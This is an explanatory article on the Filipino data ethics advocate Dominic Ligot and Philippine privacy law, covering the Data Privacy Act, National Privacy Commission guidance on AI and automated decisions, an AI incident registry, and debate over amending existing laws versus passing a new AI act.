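# Dominic Ligot on data ethics and responsible AI in the Philippines

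## Who Ligot is and what the Data Privacy Act requires

Dominic "Doc" Ligot is a Filipino data scientist, entrepreneur and columnist who campaigns on data ethics, the study and practice of collecting, using and sharing data without wronging the people it describes or affects. He founded the Philippine data analytics company CirroLytix and the advocacy community Data and AI Ethics PH. Much of his public work concerns responsible AI, which means building and using artificial intelligence under commitments such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The law most relevant to that work is Republic Act No. 10173, the Data Privacy Act of 2012. Ligot has argued that Congress should amend it instead of passing a separate AI law.

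The information about Ligot's finance career comes from a speaker biography, MMA Global's *Dominic Ligot*. It lists him as head of global risk analytics, and of governance, regulatory, fraud and surveillance work, at the services and operations arm of ANZ, an Australian bank. It also lists him as Asia-Pacific partner for data science and analytics at Teradata, an American data company. The page gives no dates for these jobs, and speakers usually supply such biographies themselves.

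Ligot founded CirroLytix in 2017, according to UNICEF Venture Fund's *Cirrolytix's Journey to Revolutionize Dengue Prediction with AEDES* (2024), which puts the fund's investment in the company at $112,469. The fund backs technology start-ups, and its money supported AEDES, a dashboard that forecasts dengue outbreaks from health, weather and satellite data. The fund's portfolio page describes CirroLytix's clients and partners in public health, elections, human rights and agriculture.

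Ligot also has a commercial interest in the subject he campaigns on. His author profile, HackerNoon's *Dominic Ligot*, calls CirroLytix an "AI training and consulting firm". In its 2024 account for the UNICEF Venture Fund, the company wrote about building a sales funnel for AEDES, winning consulting projects and perhaps offering licensed versions of the software. A firm like his gains when organisations adopt AI and when they decide they need help to do so responsibly. His proposals for using AI on public data are also the sort of project the company takes on.

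It is less clear who runs CirroLytix now. Ateneo (2024) listed Ligot as the company's founder, chief executive and chief technology officer when it announced the advisers to a new university centre that September. Data and AI Ethics PH's *About us* names Claire San Juan-Tayco as chief executive and Ligot only as founder. A handover after September 2024 would explain the difference, but the *About us* page is undated and Ligot's HackerNoon profile still lists him as chief executive.

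Data.org's *Dominic “Doc” Ligot* credits Ligot with co-founding the Analytics Association of the Philippines, which now also has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. MMA Global describes him as a founding board member of the association and its programme lead for Project SPARTA, a national scheme for teaching data skills. Both sources are biographies. His teaching is better supported, because the University of Asia and the Pacific includes him in its own faculty list.

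Ligot chairs the Philippine AI Business Association's committee on AI ethics and safety, according to Global CIO Forum's *Dominic Vincent Ligot* and his HackerNoon profile. Market Monitor's *First AI Business Association in Asia* (2026), which reports the induction of the association's first board on 21 January 2026, calls him a founding director and does not mention the committee. The association says it aims to make AI practical, responsible and accessible for small businesses, so its ethics chair works within a group that wants more companies to use AI.

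Ligot's best-documented role is as a member of the expert advisory panel for an international scientific review of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Governments backed the review after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 30 countries and several international organisations nominated the panel. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists Ligot for the Philippines, as does the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The Philippine Star article *AI risks include child porn, existential threats* (Icamina, 2025) also reported his membership.

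SAMENA Trends (2025) identifies him as the nominee of the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), the Philippine ministry for digital policy. The magazine reprinted the article from a DICT undersecretary's website, so it is good evidence of who nominated him. It is weaker evidence that he "contributed significantly" to the panel's discussions, because the department is in effect vouching for its own choice.

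Ligot's membership may have lapsed. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2025), updated on 4 July 2025, lists the Philippines as "Awaiting nomination". The report's second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes the Philippines among the nominating countries but does not name the panel members. Data and AI Ethics PH still describes Ligot as the country's representative.

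The seat also carried limited authority, since panel members advised the chair while an independent writing team had full discretion over the content. The 2025 edition recommends no specific policies and, according to its disclaimer, does not represent the views of any individual adviser. Ligot's nomination shows that a government department regarded him as an expert, but it does not support his views on Philippine privacy law, which have to be judged against the text of the Act.

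### What the Act covers

The declared aims of the *Data Privacy Act of 2012*, passed by the Congress of the Philippines, are to protect the human right of privacy and to keep information flowing freely for innovation and growth. It applies to both government and private organisations. The data subject is the person the personal data is about. The personal information controller is the organisation that controls the collection or use of the data, and it may hire a processor to handle the data on its behalf.

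Under the Data Privacy Act, personal information is anything that reveals a person's identity or would let the holder work it out, either directly or by adding other information. The Act also defines a broad second category, sensitive personal information. This covers race, ethnic origin, marital status, age, colour, and religious, philosophical or political affiliations. It also covers health, education, genetics, sexual life, criminal proceedings, and government-issued items such as social security numbers, licences and tax returns. Even a spreadsheet of names, ages and schooling therefore contains sensitive personal information.

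The distinction determines which lawful grounds apply. A controller needs at least one ground from Section 12 to process ordinary personal information. Section 13 prohibits processing sensitive information except in the cases it lists.

| Ground | Ordinary information (Section 12) | Sensitive information (Section 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes | Yes, if specific to the purpose and given beforehand |
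| Contract with the data subject | Yes | No |
| Law | Yes, to meet a legal obligation | Yes, if existing law provides for the processing and guarantees protection |
| Life and health | Yes, for the data subject's vital interests | Yes, for anyone's life and health, if the data subject cannot consent |
| Emergency, public order, public functions | Yes | No general ground, though Section 13 allows for data "provided to government or public authority" |
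| Legitimate interests of the controller or a third party | Yes, unless the data subject's constitutional rights override them | No |
| Medical treatment | No separate ground | Yes, by a practitioner or institution with adequate protection |
| Non-commercial work of public organisations | No separate ground | Yes, for their own members, with consent and no transfer to others |
| Court proceedings and legal claims | No separate ground | Yes |

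Consent has to be freely given, specific and informed, and the controller needs written, electronic or recorded evidence of it. That standard is hard to meet for anyone building an AI system from large collections of data. In his blog post *On Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, the privacy lawyer Ken Regum calls consent generally impractical at such volumes, partly because people can withdraw it. Legitimate interest would work better, he writes, but in the Philippines it covers only ordinary personal information. A developer who relies on it must therefore filter out sensitive information, and there may be little left because the definition of sensitive information includes age and education.

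Even with a lawful ground, every controller must follow Section 11's principles of transparency, legitimate purpose and proportionality. People should know that someone is processing their data and why. The controller must declare a specific purpose, before collection or as soon as practicable afterwards, and later uses must be compatible with it. The data must be accurate, relevant and no more than the purpose needs, and the controller may keep it only as long as that purpose, a legal claim, a legitimate business purpose or another law requires. The purpose requirement is the main obstacle when an organisation decides to train a model on records it gathered years ago for something else.

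Section 4 excludes several kinds of information from the Act, including facts about a public official's position or functions, the terms of service contracts with government, and the names of people who receive licences, permits or other discretionary financial benefits. It also excludes personal information processed for journalistic, artistic, literary or research purposes, and information necessary for the functions of public authority. Section 19 lifts data subjects' rights when their information is used only for scientific or statistical research and nobody makes a decision about them based on it. A statistician who counts dengue cases from clinic records can use that provision, but an agency that uses software to pick out individual patients from the same records cannot.

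Where the Act applies, Section 16 entitles people to be told that a controller is processing their data, why, for how long, and who will receive it. They can demand access to the data and have errors corrected. They can also have data blocked or destroyed if there is substantial proof that it is, for example, false, outdated or unlawfully obtained. They can claim damages as well. Section 18 adds a right to a portable electronic copy of the data.

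The National Privacy Commission (NPC) has primary responsibility for enforcing the Act. It is an independent body that the Act attaches to the DICT, the department that nominated Ligot to the safety panel. The President appoints its commissioner and two deputies for three-year terms. The NPC investigates and decides complaints, awards compensation, and can order an organisation to stop processing data, temporarily or permanently, if it finds that the processing harms national security and the public interest. It can also compel government agencies to act on privacy matters. It interprets the Act and may propose amendments.

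The commission can only recommend that the Department of Justice prosecute criminal offences, though the penalties set by the Act are heavy. Unauthorised processing of ordinary personal information carries one to three years in prison and a fine of 500,000 to 2 million pesos. For sensitive information, the penalty is three to six years and a fine of up to 4 million pesos. Section 35 imposes the maximum penalty when an offence involves at least 100 people, a threshold almost any AI training dataset would meet.

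### Automated decisions

Automated decision-making means using a computer to make a decision about a person, with little or no human judgement. The Act covers it in a single list item, Section 16(c)(6), which lets data subjects demand reasonable access to information on automated processes where their data will be, or is likely to be, "the sole basis for any decision" that significantly affects them.

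This is only a right to information, and the person must ask for it. It does not let anyone refuse or overturn an automated decision, or have a human review it. The word "sole" also leaves a lot of room for argument. A lender whose software rejects applicants outright is covered, but one whose loan officer glances at the score before signing could argue that it is not.

The *Implementing Rules and Regulations of Republic Act No. 10173*, which the National Privacy Commission (NPC) issued on 24 August 2016, go further than the Act. Section 34 widens the right to be informed to include the existence of automated decision-making and profiling, and gives data subjects a right to object to automated processing. Section 48 requires controllers to notify the NPC when automated processing becomes the sole basis for decisions that significantly affect people. It also forbids decisions with legal effects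 that are based solely on automated processing, unless the data subject consents.

That last rule is the nearest thing in Philippine privacy law to a right to a human decision. Like the statute, it may not cover a decision that includes a token human step, and a company can try to obtain consent in the small print. The commission can also amend the rule without going to Congress, because it is in regulations. The NPC has since added detail on the notification duty. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a law-firm guide, cites Circular No. 2022-04, under which organisations register their data processing systems and give notice of automated decision-making or profiling.

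### The commission's guidance on AI

The National Privacy Commission (NPC) holds that the Act already governs AI. In a 2024 advisory opinion, which Regum quotes, the commission saw "no manifest conflict" between the use of AI and the Act, because the law does not distinguish between technologies. It issued fuller guidance on 19 December 2024 in *NPC Advisory No. 2024-04* (2024), which applies whenever the development or deployment of an AI system involves personal data and expressly includes training and testing.

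Controllers must be able to explain why an AI system processes personal data, what factors and inputs it considers, what output they expect and how it may affect people. They remain accountable when they outsource the work. They must look for systemic, human and statistical bias in their systems and limit its effects. By default, they must leave out personal data that is unlikely to improve the system. The commission also prohibits "AI washing", its term for overstating AI's role in a way that harms data subjects.

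The advisory sets much stricter requirements for automated decisions than the Act does. If the effects of such a decision pose a significant risk to people's rights and freedoms, the controller must provide for "meaningful human intervention" by staff with the competence and authority to intervene. It must also give data subjects a way to question and contest the decision. A loan officer with no authority to overrule the software would not meet the requirement for human intervention.

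The commission holds that personal data keeps its legal protection after it becomes public, citing its 2019 decision in a complaint. A controller, including an AI developer who gathers data from the open web, therefore still needs a lawful ground to use it. A developer also cannot refuse a request to correct or erase personal data merely because the data is already in a training set. If the request is not feasible, the developer must explain why and come as close as possible to the result the person wanted.

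The NPC issued the advisory under its function of publishing a guide to data protection laws and its power to make rules for carrying out the Act. The advisory has no penalty clause, and nobody can go to prison for breaching it alone. But an organisation that ignores it may well breach the Act or the implementing rules, and the NPC itself will hear the complaint.

Its force therefore varies by duty, depending on how firmly each rests on the law. The need for a lawful ground comes straight from Sections 12 and 13. The suggestion that controllers create an AI ethics board rests on general provisions about security and accountability that do not mention one. The National Privacy Commission cites Section 16 for the duty to let people contest automated decisions, but that section allows a person to dispute inaccurate data and does not expressly allow them to dispute a decision that software reached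 from accurate data. A rejected borrower whose records are correct would have to persuade the commission, and perhaps a court, to read the section broadly. Section 38 of the Act would help, because it resolves doubts about the law's meaning in favour of the person whose data is at stake.

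## The community he founded and its record of AI harms

Ligot founded Data Ethics PH, now called Data and AI Ethics PH, because he thought Filipinos were adopting AI faster than they were discussing its consequences. In *Doc Ligot on AI, Impact, and Why the Philippines Needs 1 Million AI Workers*, Ligot (2025) recalls that in 2019 "no one was really talking about fairness, bias, consent, accountability". He wanted a community that would guide innovation without stopping it. The interview is good evidence of his views but much weaker evidence of his achievements, because it appeared on the Financial Adviser website under his own byline and ends by inviting readers to contact him for training.

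About 200 people attended the group's first meeting, according to *Data rights are human rights, say experts*, a report in the newspaper Malaya. Ligot opened the session with the group's two mottos, "data rights are human rights" and "social problems are data problems". According to the report, data scientists, analysts, students and business leaders had formed the group late the previous year. That fits a 2019 founding if the meeting took place in early 2020, though the online copy has no reliable date. The report also suggests that the founding was a joint effort. Data.org's *Dominic “Doc” Ligot* credits him with co-founding the community, while the community's own website calls him its founder.

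Malaya's report begins with employees of a Manila media company who discovered that their salaries had become common knowledge at work. The company did nothing, apparently because the leak had caused no "damages". The newspaper argues that such a leak is wrong whether or not a law covers it. But salaries are personal information under the Data Privacy Act, so the employees may also have had a legal complaint. At the meeting, Carlo Almendral, the founder of Adaptive AI, said, "Just because you can, doesn't mean you should," which separates ethics from compliance more clearly than the salary example does.

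Speakers also complained about an "inordinate focus on data privacy and security". Data.org's biography lists both among the community's six issues. The other four are AI-driven discrimination, liability for the harm data and algorithms cause, data ownership, and data poverty, Ligot's term for being unable to get or use data that could improve one's life.

Malaya's report describes data poverty as a problem for companies and government, but in the 2025 interview Ligot applies the term to ordinary people and calls it a matter of equity. In either sense, reducing data poverty tends to conflict with protecting privacy, because it usually requires someone to collect or release more data, when privacy often requires them to collect or release less. The community campaigns on both issues without ranking them.

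The motto about social problems has a similar difficulty. Ligot explains that every crisis leaves a trail of data, and that people who find the patterns can act on them. Nick Tobia, a fellow of the National Centre for Peace and Conflict Studies, gave the best reply at that first meeting when he said that people have to speak for data, and that this is always a political decision. A map of dengue cases can show a city where to spray, but the city still has to decide which district should wait.

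The online group has since become an organisation, Data and AI Ethics PH, which describes itself as a non-profit based in Pasig, Metro Manila. Its executive director and chief AI ethicist is Carl Javier, a writer and educator. The team also includes Noemi Mejia, a technology lawyer and former machine learning engineer; Karol See, a product manager with a master's degree in AI ethics; and Claire San Juan-Tayco of Ligot's company, CirroLytix. The team page has no information on how the non-profit and CirroLytix divide their work or who funds the non-profit, an awkward omission for a group that campaigns on accountability.

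### Responsible AI, fire and overregulation

In the 2025 interview, Ligot described responsible AI in real life as AI that "doesn't betray your trust". He said it does not steal people's data, lie to them, or harm them "just because they don't fit the algorithm", and he called it "AI with a conscience".

The three prohibitions are a reasonable start. A company could ask whether it obtained its data properly, whether its chatbot misleads customers, and whether its software fails some groups more often than others. But Ligot does not say how much error is too much, who should check, or what a company should do when the aims conflict, as they may when it needs data on ethnicity or age to find out whether its system discriminates. The line about conscience is less useful, because software has no conscience and the people who build and deploy it have to answer for it.

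Ligot then compared AI to fire, which can cook dinner or burn down the house. "So we need fire exits", he said, meaning safety protocols, clear guidelines and human oversight. The comparison works as an argument against both banning AI and leaving it alone. It fits poorly with his later worry in the same interview that government might overregulate AI and kill innovation. Buildings have fire exits largely because the law requires them and inspectors check. Ligot did not say which rules would be excessive, so his remarks are of little help to a legislator deciding which safety rules are necessary.

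He had been more specific a year earlier, in July 2024, when the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism asked him about the pricing software of Grab, the country's dominant ride-hailing company. Ligot proposed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, modelled on the privacy impact assessments that organisations already carry out. It would be a checklist of the risks an algorithm poses, and someone would have to sign it before the algorithm was used. If the system later caused harm, everyone would know who had accepted the risk.

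Someone could apply that principle, but the person who signs may be comfortable with a risk that falls on somebody else, such as a passenger who has no other way home. A form kept in the company's files would not help that passenger. Ligot also told the centre that new laws were needed on algorithmic liabilities, so he fears overregulation but does not object to regulation in general. The article introduces him only as CirroLytix's co-founder, although Data.org's undated biography lists him as a trustee of the centre.

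### Talks and training

Other talks by the community's leaders mix ethics with business. Mirasol (2025) interviewed Javier for a podcast by the newspaper BusinessWorld, and they discussed how AI can worsen inequality in a country where people still struggle to get online. In another podcast, Swarm's *Playing the AI consulting game*, Ligot discussed AI safety, humanitarian uses of AI, and how AI consultants can find a market. The community also backed a 2023 petition, the *Public Call on Ethics, Safety, and Governance of AI in the Philippines*.

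Project SPARTA is the largest training effort connected with Ligot. The Department of Science and Technology and the Development Academy of the Philippines, a government training body, launched it in 2020 with the Analytics Association of the Philippines, which he co-founded. According to the Philippine News Agency's *DOST launches 'SPARTA' for data analytics training*, the department set aside 50.84 million pesos for three years. Sevilla (2025) writes in *Synergy of Non-Degree Data Upskilling Programs and Higher Education* that scholars took free online courses at their own pace and promised to complete them honestly. The project aimed to train and graduate 30,000 people.

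The community's website puts the number of professionals trained at over 40,000. The Development Academy of the Philippines' *Over 2,300 SPARTA scholars complete main, microspecialization pathways* reports that just over 700 people graduated from the main courses and nearly 1,600 from shorter specialisations at a 2023 ceremony. The website's figure may include everyone who enrolled or finished a single course, and the ceremony figures may leave out earlier graduates. Neither source shows that 40,000 people completed a full programme.

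Ligot's part in the project is also unclear. Swarm says he led its development, but the academy names its vice president, Alan Cajes, as project lead. The two could have led different parts, and the community's website credits San Juan-Tayco with leading the curriculum. Sevilla describes courses built around the association's model of the skills that analytics jobs need, so SPARTA doesn't show that thousands of Filipinos studied data ethics. It is evidence of Ligot's interest in data poverty, since it taught people skills for free.

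His advice to beginners in the 2025 interview has the same emphasis. He wants a million Filipinos to be able to build, use or understand AI, and he tells newcomers to open ChatGPT, ask questions and lose their fear. He does not warn them about typing in a client's records or a patient's name, probably the first data ethics problem many of them will face.

### The policy tracker and citizen tools

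On its home page, Data and AI Ethics PH offers a log of government policy, a registry of AI incidents, and free tools for filing complaints with the NPC, checking AI risks and analysing privacy policies. The complaint tool has the clearest use, because a complaint can lead to compensation. The community also says there that journalists cite the policy log and policymakers refer to it, but gives no examples.

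Data and AI Ethics PH's *PH Data and AI Policy Tracker* had five entries in March 2026: the Data Privacy Act, an NPC circular, a Senate bill on AI governance, a House bill against deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI), and an AI roadmap from the DICT. None had a link, and the bills had no numbers, which made the texts harder to find. The tracker also labelled the Data Privacy Act a Senate bill, although it has been law since 2012.

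The entry on the NPC circular is wrong. It gives the title of Circular 2023-01 as "Guidelines on AI and Automated Decision-Making", dates it to 15 March 2023, and describes a duty to assess privacy risks before deploying AI. The National Privacy Commission (2024) lists the circular as "Schedule of Fees and Charges" in its compendium of issuances, and the government's register of regulations gives the same title (National Privacy Commission, 2023). According to Baker McKenzie (2023), the circular took effect on 8 June 2023 and covers charges for filing complaints, mediation and registration.

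The error goes beyond the title, because none of the seven 2023 circulars in the compendium is about AI. The commission's detailed guidance on AI came in December 2024, in the advisory that the tracker left out. A company that relied on the tracker would cite a fee schedule as its authority and miss the advisory it needed. A link to the original would have exposed the mistake at once.

### Three entries in the incident registry

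Data and AI Ethics PH collects reports from the public in its *PH AI Incident Registry*, which it describes as the only centralised record of its kind in the country. The registry had three entries in May 2026.

One entry, dated 12 May 2025, alleges that deepfake videos on Facebook and TikTok showed midterm election candidates making false statements about their policies. Such videos are unethical because they lead voters to judge candidates by words they never spoke, and because they use people's likenesses without their consent. The entry gives no source, but there is good evidence that election deepfakes circulated. Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, counted 35 altered claims that partners in the fact-checking coalition Tsek.ph had identified between 11 February and 10 May. Eleven of these probably involved deepfakes.

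Their examples do not quite match the registry's description, because none shows a candidate misstating a policy. They include an invented quarrel between President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and Elon Musk, an AI-generated avatar endorsing a Senate candidate, and footage that placed left-wing candidates among armed rebels. Tsek.ph's *AI-manipulated Liza Marcos video misused to promote Duterte candidates* traces another to a TikTok post of 1 May, which reused a fake clip of the First Lady dancing that someone had uploaded to YouTube with the tags "ai" and "funny". Videos of candidates misstating policies may well exist, but the registry needs to cite one. The other 24 altered claims involved simpler tricks such as misleading cuts and doctored images, so a record limited to AI would miss most of the deception the fact-checkers found.

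The entry's status, "No Action Taken", is also hard to interpret. The Commission on Elections required campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Manila Bulletin's *Gov't launches anti-deepfake task force, AI tool* reports a government effort announced that March. South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down covert influence networks targeting Philippines midterm elections* reports that TikTok removed three networks totaling 189 accounts in April. Perhaps nobody acted on the videos the contributor had in mind, but the entry does not identify them.

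The ride-hailing entry, dated 20 February 2025, alleges that an unnamed company's surge pricing, the extra charge when demand exceeds supply, was consistently higher in poorer barangays of Metro Manila than in business districts for similar distances, even outside peak hours. A barangay is the smallest unit of local government. An algorithm can produce that result without using income data, because location can stand in for income. The entry credits Rappler, a Philippine news site, but gives no headline or link, and web searches found no matching report.

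The best available data suggests the opposite. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (2024) had 20 researchers try to book Grab cars on ten Metro Manila routes, every hour from 6 a.m. to midnight, for a week in February 2024. It counted anything above the government-approved fare (45 pesos plus 15 per kilometre and 2 per minute) as the surge charge. Surge rates were higher on average for pick-ups in Makati and Taguig, which contain major business districts, and in Las Piñas and Pasig. They were lower in Manila, Parañaque, Pasay and Valenzuela. On one Saturday afternoon, a six-kilometre ride from Makati to Taguig had a surge charge of 166 pesos, compared with 64 pesos for a similar distance within Valenzuela.

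The researchers also found a surge charge on every ride they tried to book. An off-peak surcharge in a poor district therefore proves little by itself, since passengers in rich districts paid one too. Still, the study does not refute the registry entry. It covered ten routes in one week, a year before the entry's date. It also did not test for income, and the cities it compared contain both rich and poor barangays. A proper test would match trips by distance, hour and traffic across barangays of known income, over a longer period.

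Outsiders would find that harder now because only Grab has the demand figures, and the online fare checker that supplied much of the centre's data had disappeared by June 2024. The transport regulator later ordered companies to halve surge charges. It then moved the start to 20 December 2025 after Grab and others objected, according to Manila Bulletin's *Surge pricing cap implementation for TNVS moved to Dec. 20* (2025). A general cut makes rides cheaper but does not show whether the algorithm treats poorer districts worse.

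According to the remaining entry, dated 3 November 2024, sellers on the messaging service Telegram allegedly offered passport numbers and employment contracts of overseas Filipino workers. The data allegedly came from hacked databases at recruitment agencies. The harm would be serious, since criminals could use such documents for identity theft or fake job offers. The workers' consent to share their data with an agency would be little comfort, because they can hardly refuse to provide a passport if they want a job abroad.

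But the entry names no agency, Telegram channel or source, and searches find no news report of the sale. The entry is marked "Under Investigation" but doesn't say who is investigating. ABS-CBN News covered an alleged leak of passports and other records in April 2023 that officials thought might involve job applications, but that was a different event. Offers of stolen data can also be fraudulent. In the same month as the registry entry, the Inquirer's *Data breach info from 'dark web' forums can be fake* (2024) reported that officials had dismissed a supposed hack of the government's eGovPH app as an attempted scam. The Telegram sale may have happened, but it remains an allegation. The entry also doesn't mention AI, so it belongs in a register of data breaches.

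Three reports cannot show how common AI harm is in the Philippines, whether it is growing, or which companies cause most of it. People report only what they notice, and a borrower rejected because of a hidden score may never know there was anything to report. A small registry can still preserve leads. The surge-pricing entry, for example, contains a question that a journalist with enough data could test, even if the answer turns out to be no.

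To do that well, the registry would have to record separately how far a claim has been checked and what officials have done about it. Its present labels cover only the official response, and "Under Investigation" can make an unsupported claim look partly confirmed. Cabato (2024), in *Cybersecurity group sorry for giving 'inaccurate info' on PSA data leak*, reported that another volunteer group, Deep Web Konek, apologised for publishing poorly verified claims about a leak from the national statistics agency.

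## His case for amending the Data Privacy Act instead of writing an AI law

Ligot's name is on a statement of 12 May 2023 that asked Congress for new AI laws. The Ambit, a civic organisation that campaigns on AI governance in developing countries, issued the *Public Call on Ethics, Safety, and Governance of AI in the Philippines* through its Philippine council. The statement lists Ligot among the council's two co-chairs and five founding members. The council concluded that the Data Privacy Act, the Cybercrime Prevention Act and the Intellectual Property Code "are not enough to safeguard the Filipino people" from the risks of AI. It wanted laws on algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis" (realistic synthetic media), and called these only a beginning.

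The council also complained that legislators were working piecemeal. Senator Imee Marcos had suggested amending the intellectual property, penal and cybercrime laws, and Representative Jose Salceda was sponsoring a bill to amend the intellectual property law. The council preferred comprehensive bills and welcomed two that House members had just filed. It also asked for a national committee on AI ethics and safety with members from outside the capital, a ban on using generative AI to manipulate or harm children and other vulnerable groups, and fixed deadlines for dealing with complaints.

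By December 2025 Ligot was arguing for amending existing laws. In his column *Stop Writing New AI Laws. Amend the Old Ones* (2025), he writes that legislators who propose a "Philippine AI Act" or an "AI Bill of Rights" are about to repeat the mistake of the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012. He says Congress tried to cover every online offence at once and produced overlaps, ambiguities and an online libel provision that people have used against journalists and critics. He expects a separate AI law to confuse regulators and courts, duplicate existing rules and leave loopholes where the statutes do not fit together.

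The cybercrime law is an awkward example for Ligot because, in substance, it did what he recommends for AI and extended an old rule to a new technology. In 2012 Congress took the libel offence from the Revised Penal Code of 1930, applied it to computer systems and raised the penalty. It did this in a new statute, but the old rule's faults carried over. Ligot also wants Congress to expand the same cybercrime law he criticises. The episode is a good argument for careful drafting, but it is little help in deciding between an amendment and a new act.

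He proposes that Congress amend the Data Privacy Act to define automated decision-making in the context of AI, guarantee an explanation to people affected by algorithmic decisions, and require human intervention in high-stakes cases such as credit scoring and job applications. Without a basis in statute, he writes, the NPC's advisories on AI remain "soft guidance". That is a fair description of the advisories, but he leaves out the commission's implementing rules, which are binding and already restrict some fully automated decisions.

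His plans for the other laws are just as brief:

- **Cybercrime:** Congress would extend the law to AI-generated content and malicious autonomous systems, so that investigators need not wonder whether they have jurisdiction. This may be the least necessary change. The privacy lawyer Edsel Tupaz points out in *Philippines AI Note* (2026) that the law already applies when criminals use AI for fraud, identity theft or illegal access.
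- **Intellectual property:** It would settle who owns works made with AI and give partial protection to works that machines largely generate.
- **Labour:** Employers would have to disclose AI's part in decisions about staff, have people review recommendations to hire or fire, and retrain workers when they automate jobs. The law would also protect workers from invasive surveillance.

The 2023 statement and the 2025 column both say that the existing laws fall short, but they conflict over the remedy. Ligot's four sets of amendments resemble the piecemeal approach the council criticised, and the comprehensive bills it welcomed are the kind he now calls "legislating for headlines". Ligot, a founding member of the council, may have changed his mind or may never have shared its view on this point. The column does not mention the statement. His July 2024 call for new laws on algorithmic liabilities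 is closer to the council's view, though he might count an amendment as a new law.

Two other columns do little to settle the matter. In *The Philippines at an AI Crossroads*, written in September 2025 with investors in mind, he warns that rules as strict as the European Union's could raise costs and slow adoption by start-ups and small firms, but adds that thoughtful regulation could give investors confidence. In *Behind the Scenes of AI Regulation*, published in April 2026, he thanks Noemi Dado of the Manila Times for an article about "our work in AI regulation". He describes long meetings and says he wants systems that understand the local language and rules that consider workers who may lose their jobs. But he names no bill or amendment, so the December column remains his most detailed public position.

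### A refused loan under three sets of rules

Suppose a market vendor applies to an online lender for 20,000 pesos. A model built by another company scores her on accurate records of her e-wallet payments and phone top-ups, and the lender's app refuses her within a minute. Lenders may soon use such data more often, because a House bill would require them to consider it for people without conventional banking records, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House bill allows Pinoys to use digital transactions to prove creditworthiness* (2026).

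House Bill 13, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act, is a useful comparison to Ligot's plan. It has the same stated purpose as one of the bills the Ambit's council welcomed in 2023. The House of Representatives' *HB-00013* (2025) lists Ferdinand Martin Romualdez, Andrew Julian Romualdez and Jude Acidre as sponsors.

| What the vendor wants | Present law | Ligot's amendments | House Bill 13 |
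|---|---|---|---|
| The reason for the refusal | Access to information about the automated process, if it was the sole basis | A right to an explanation | Notice that the lender uses AI, and a clear, timely explanation |
| A human decision | Limits on fully automated decisions in the implementing rules, with an exception for consent; human intervention under the NPC's advisory | Required, because he counts credit scoring as high-stakes | Human consideration if the system fails or errs, and an opt-out "where appropriate" |
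| A way to contest the result | Yes in the advisory, but not expressly in the Act when the data is accurate | No specific proposal | A right to appeal or contest |
| A check for discrimination | A duty in the advisory to look for bias | No specific proposal for lending | Testing before and during use, including for proxies |
| Somewhere to complain | The NPC | Presumably the NPC | An AI Board of six agencies, including the NPC |

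Ligot's amendments would help her most by writing requirements for an explanation and a human decision into the Act itself, but how much they helped would depend on wording he does not supply. If they defined automated decisions as only those made entirely by software, they would keep the present Act's loophole for token human review. The explanation would help her apply again if it told her that irregular top-ups lowered her score, but not if it were just a page about how scoring works.

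*DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026), from UP-CIDS, a policy centre at the University of the Philippines, reports a poll taken at a forum that May for officials, companies, academics and civil society. In the poll, 86% wanted the law to define the minimum elements of a right to explanation. Ligot's column does not list any. House Bill 13 is a little better because it requires explanations to be clear, timely and accessible, but it does not specify what they must contain.

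On paper, House Bill 13 offers the vendor more than Ligot's proposal does. She could contest the refusal, and the lender would have to guard against data that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a neighbourhood can for ethnicity. But the bill does not list poverty as a protected characteristic, and poverty may be almost the only reason she was refused.

The bill is weakest on enforcement. The AI Board could investigate her complaint, send auditors to examine the algorithm and impose fines, but it would have to act unanimously, so any one of its six members, including the national intelligence agency, could block a penalty. The bill sets no amounts for the fines. Its prison terms of six months to six years apply to prohibited uses, such as manipulation that causes harm, and do not expressly cover a lender's failure to explain a refusal.

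The bill also supports some of what Ligot says about duplication. Its section on privacy has two overlapping paragraphs. Under one, developers are to seek, as far as possible, people's permission to use their data. The next allows any proper legal basis and then repeats the Data Privacy Act's standard for consent. A lender that relies on its contract with the vendor would have trouble knowing whether it also needed her permission. In their explanatory note, the sponsors promise a ban on employers making decisions solely from AI outputs, but the bill's sections contain no such ban.

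### Harms that amendments might miss

Changing a privacy law does little about AI harms that involve nobody's personal data. In the Inquirer's *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026), Tupaz and the researcher Yanro Ferrer recall that Senator Ronald Dela Rosa shared a deepfake of student interviews about the impeachment of Vice-President Sara Duterte. If the students were invented, no data subject can complain to the NPC. According to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026), the House has since passed a bill against troll farms that also covers AI-made or manipulated images, video and audio released without disclosure and meant to mislead the public.

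Ligot partly answers this by proposing to extend the cybercrime law to AI-generated content. But his reason is that AI merely provides new ways to commit existing crimes such as fraud and identity theft, and a misleading video of people who do not exist may be neither. To punish this, Congress would have to create a new offence, whichever statute it went into. Ligot does not discuss this case, but given his complaint about online libel, he would presumably want the offence to be narrow.

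Sexual deepfakes fit his proposal more easily, since a recognisable face is personal information, but victims mainly need the material taken down quickly. In *Regulating Risk*, an article for the Foundation for Media Alternatives, Menon argues that AI's distinctive harms call for specific laws. She discusses Senate Bill 758, which would make platforms remove harmful material within 24 hours of a verified complaint and give victims a right to compensation. Ligot could reply that Congress can add the same deadline to the cybercrime law, which would be consistent with his column, but he has not proposed this.

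Supporters of an AI bill of rights have a broader objection. Manila Bulletin's *AI bill of rights needed to protect Pinoy netizens* (2026) reports that Representative Luigi Villafuerte wants one to protect Filipinos from fake news, algorithmic discrimination and invasions of privacy. He is among the sponsors of House Bill 2827, which lists such rights. They would apply equally whether a person was dealing with a lender, an employer or a hospital, while under Ligot's plan, protection could depend on which statutes Congress had amended.

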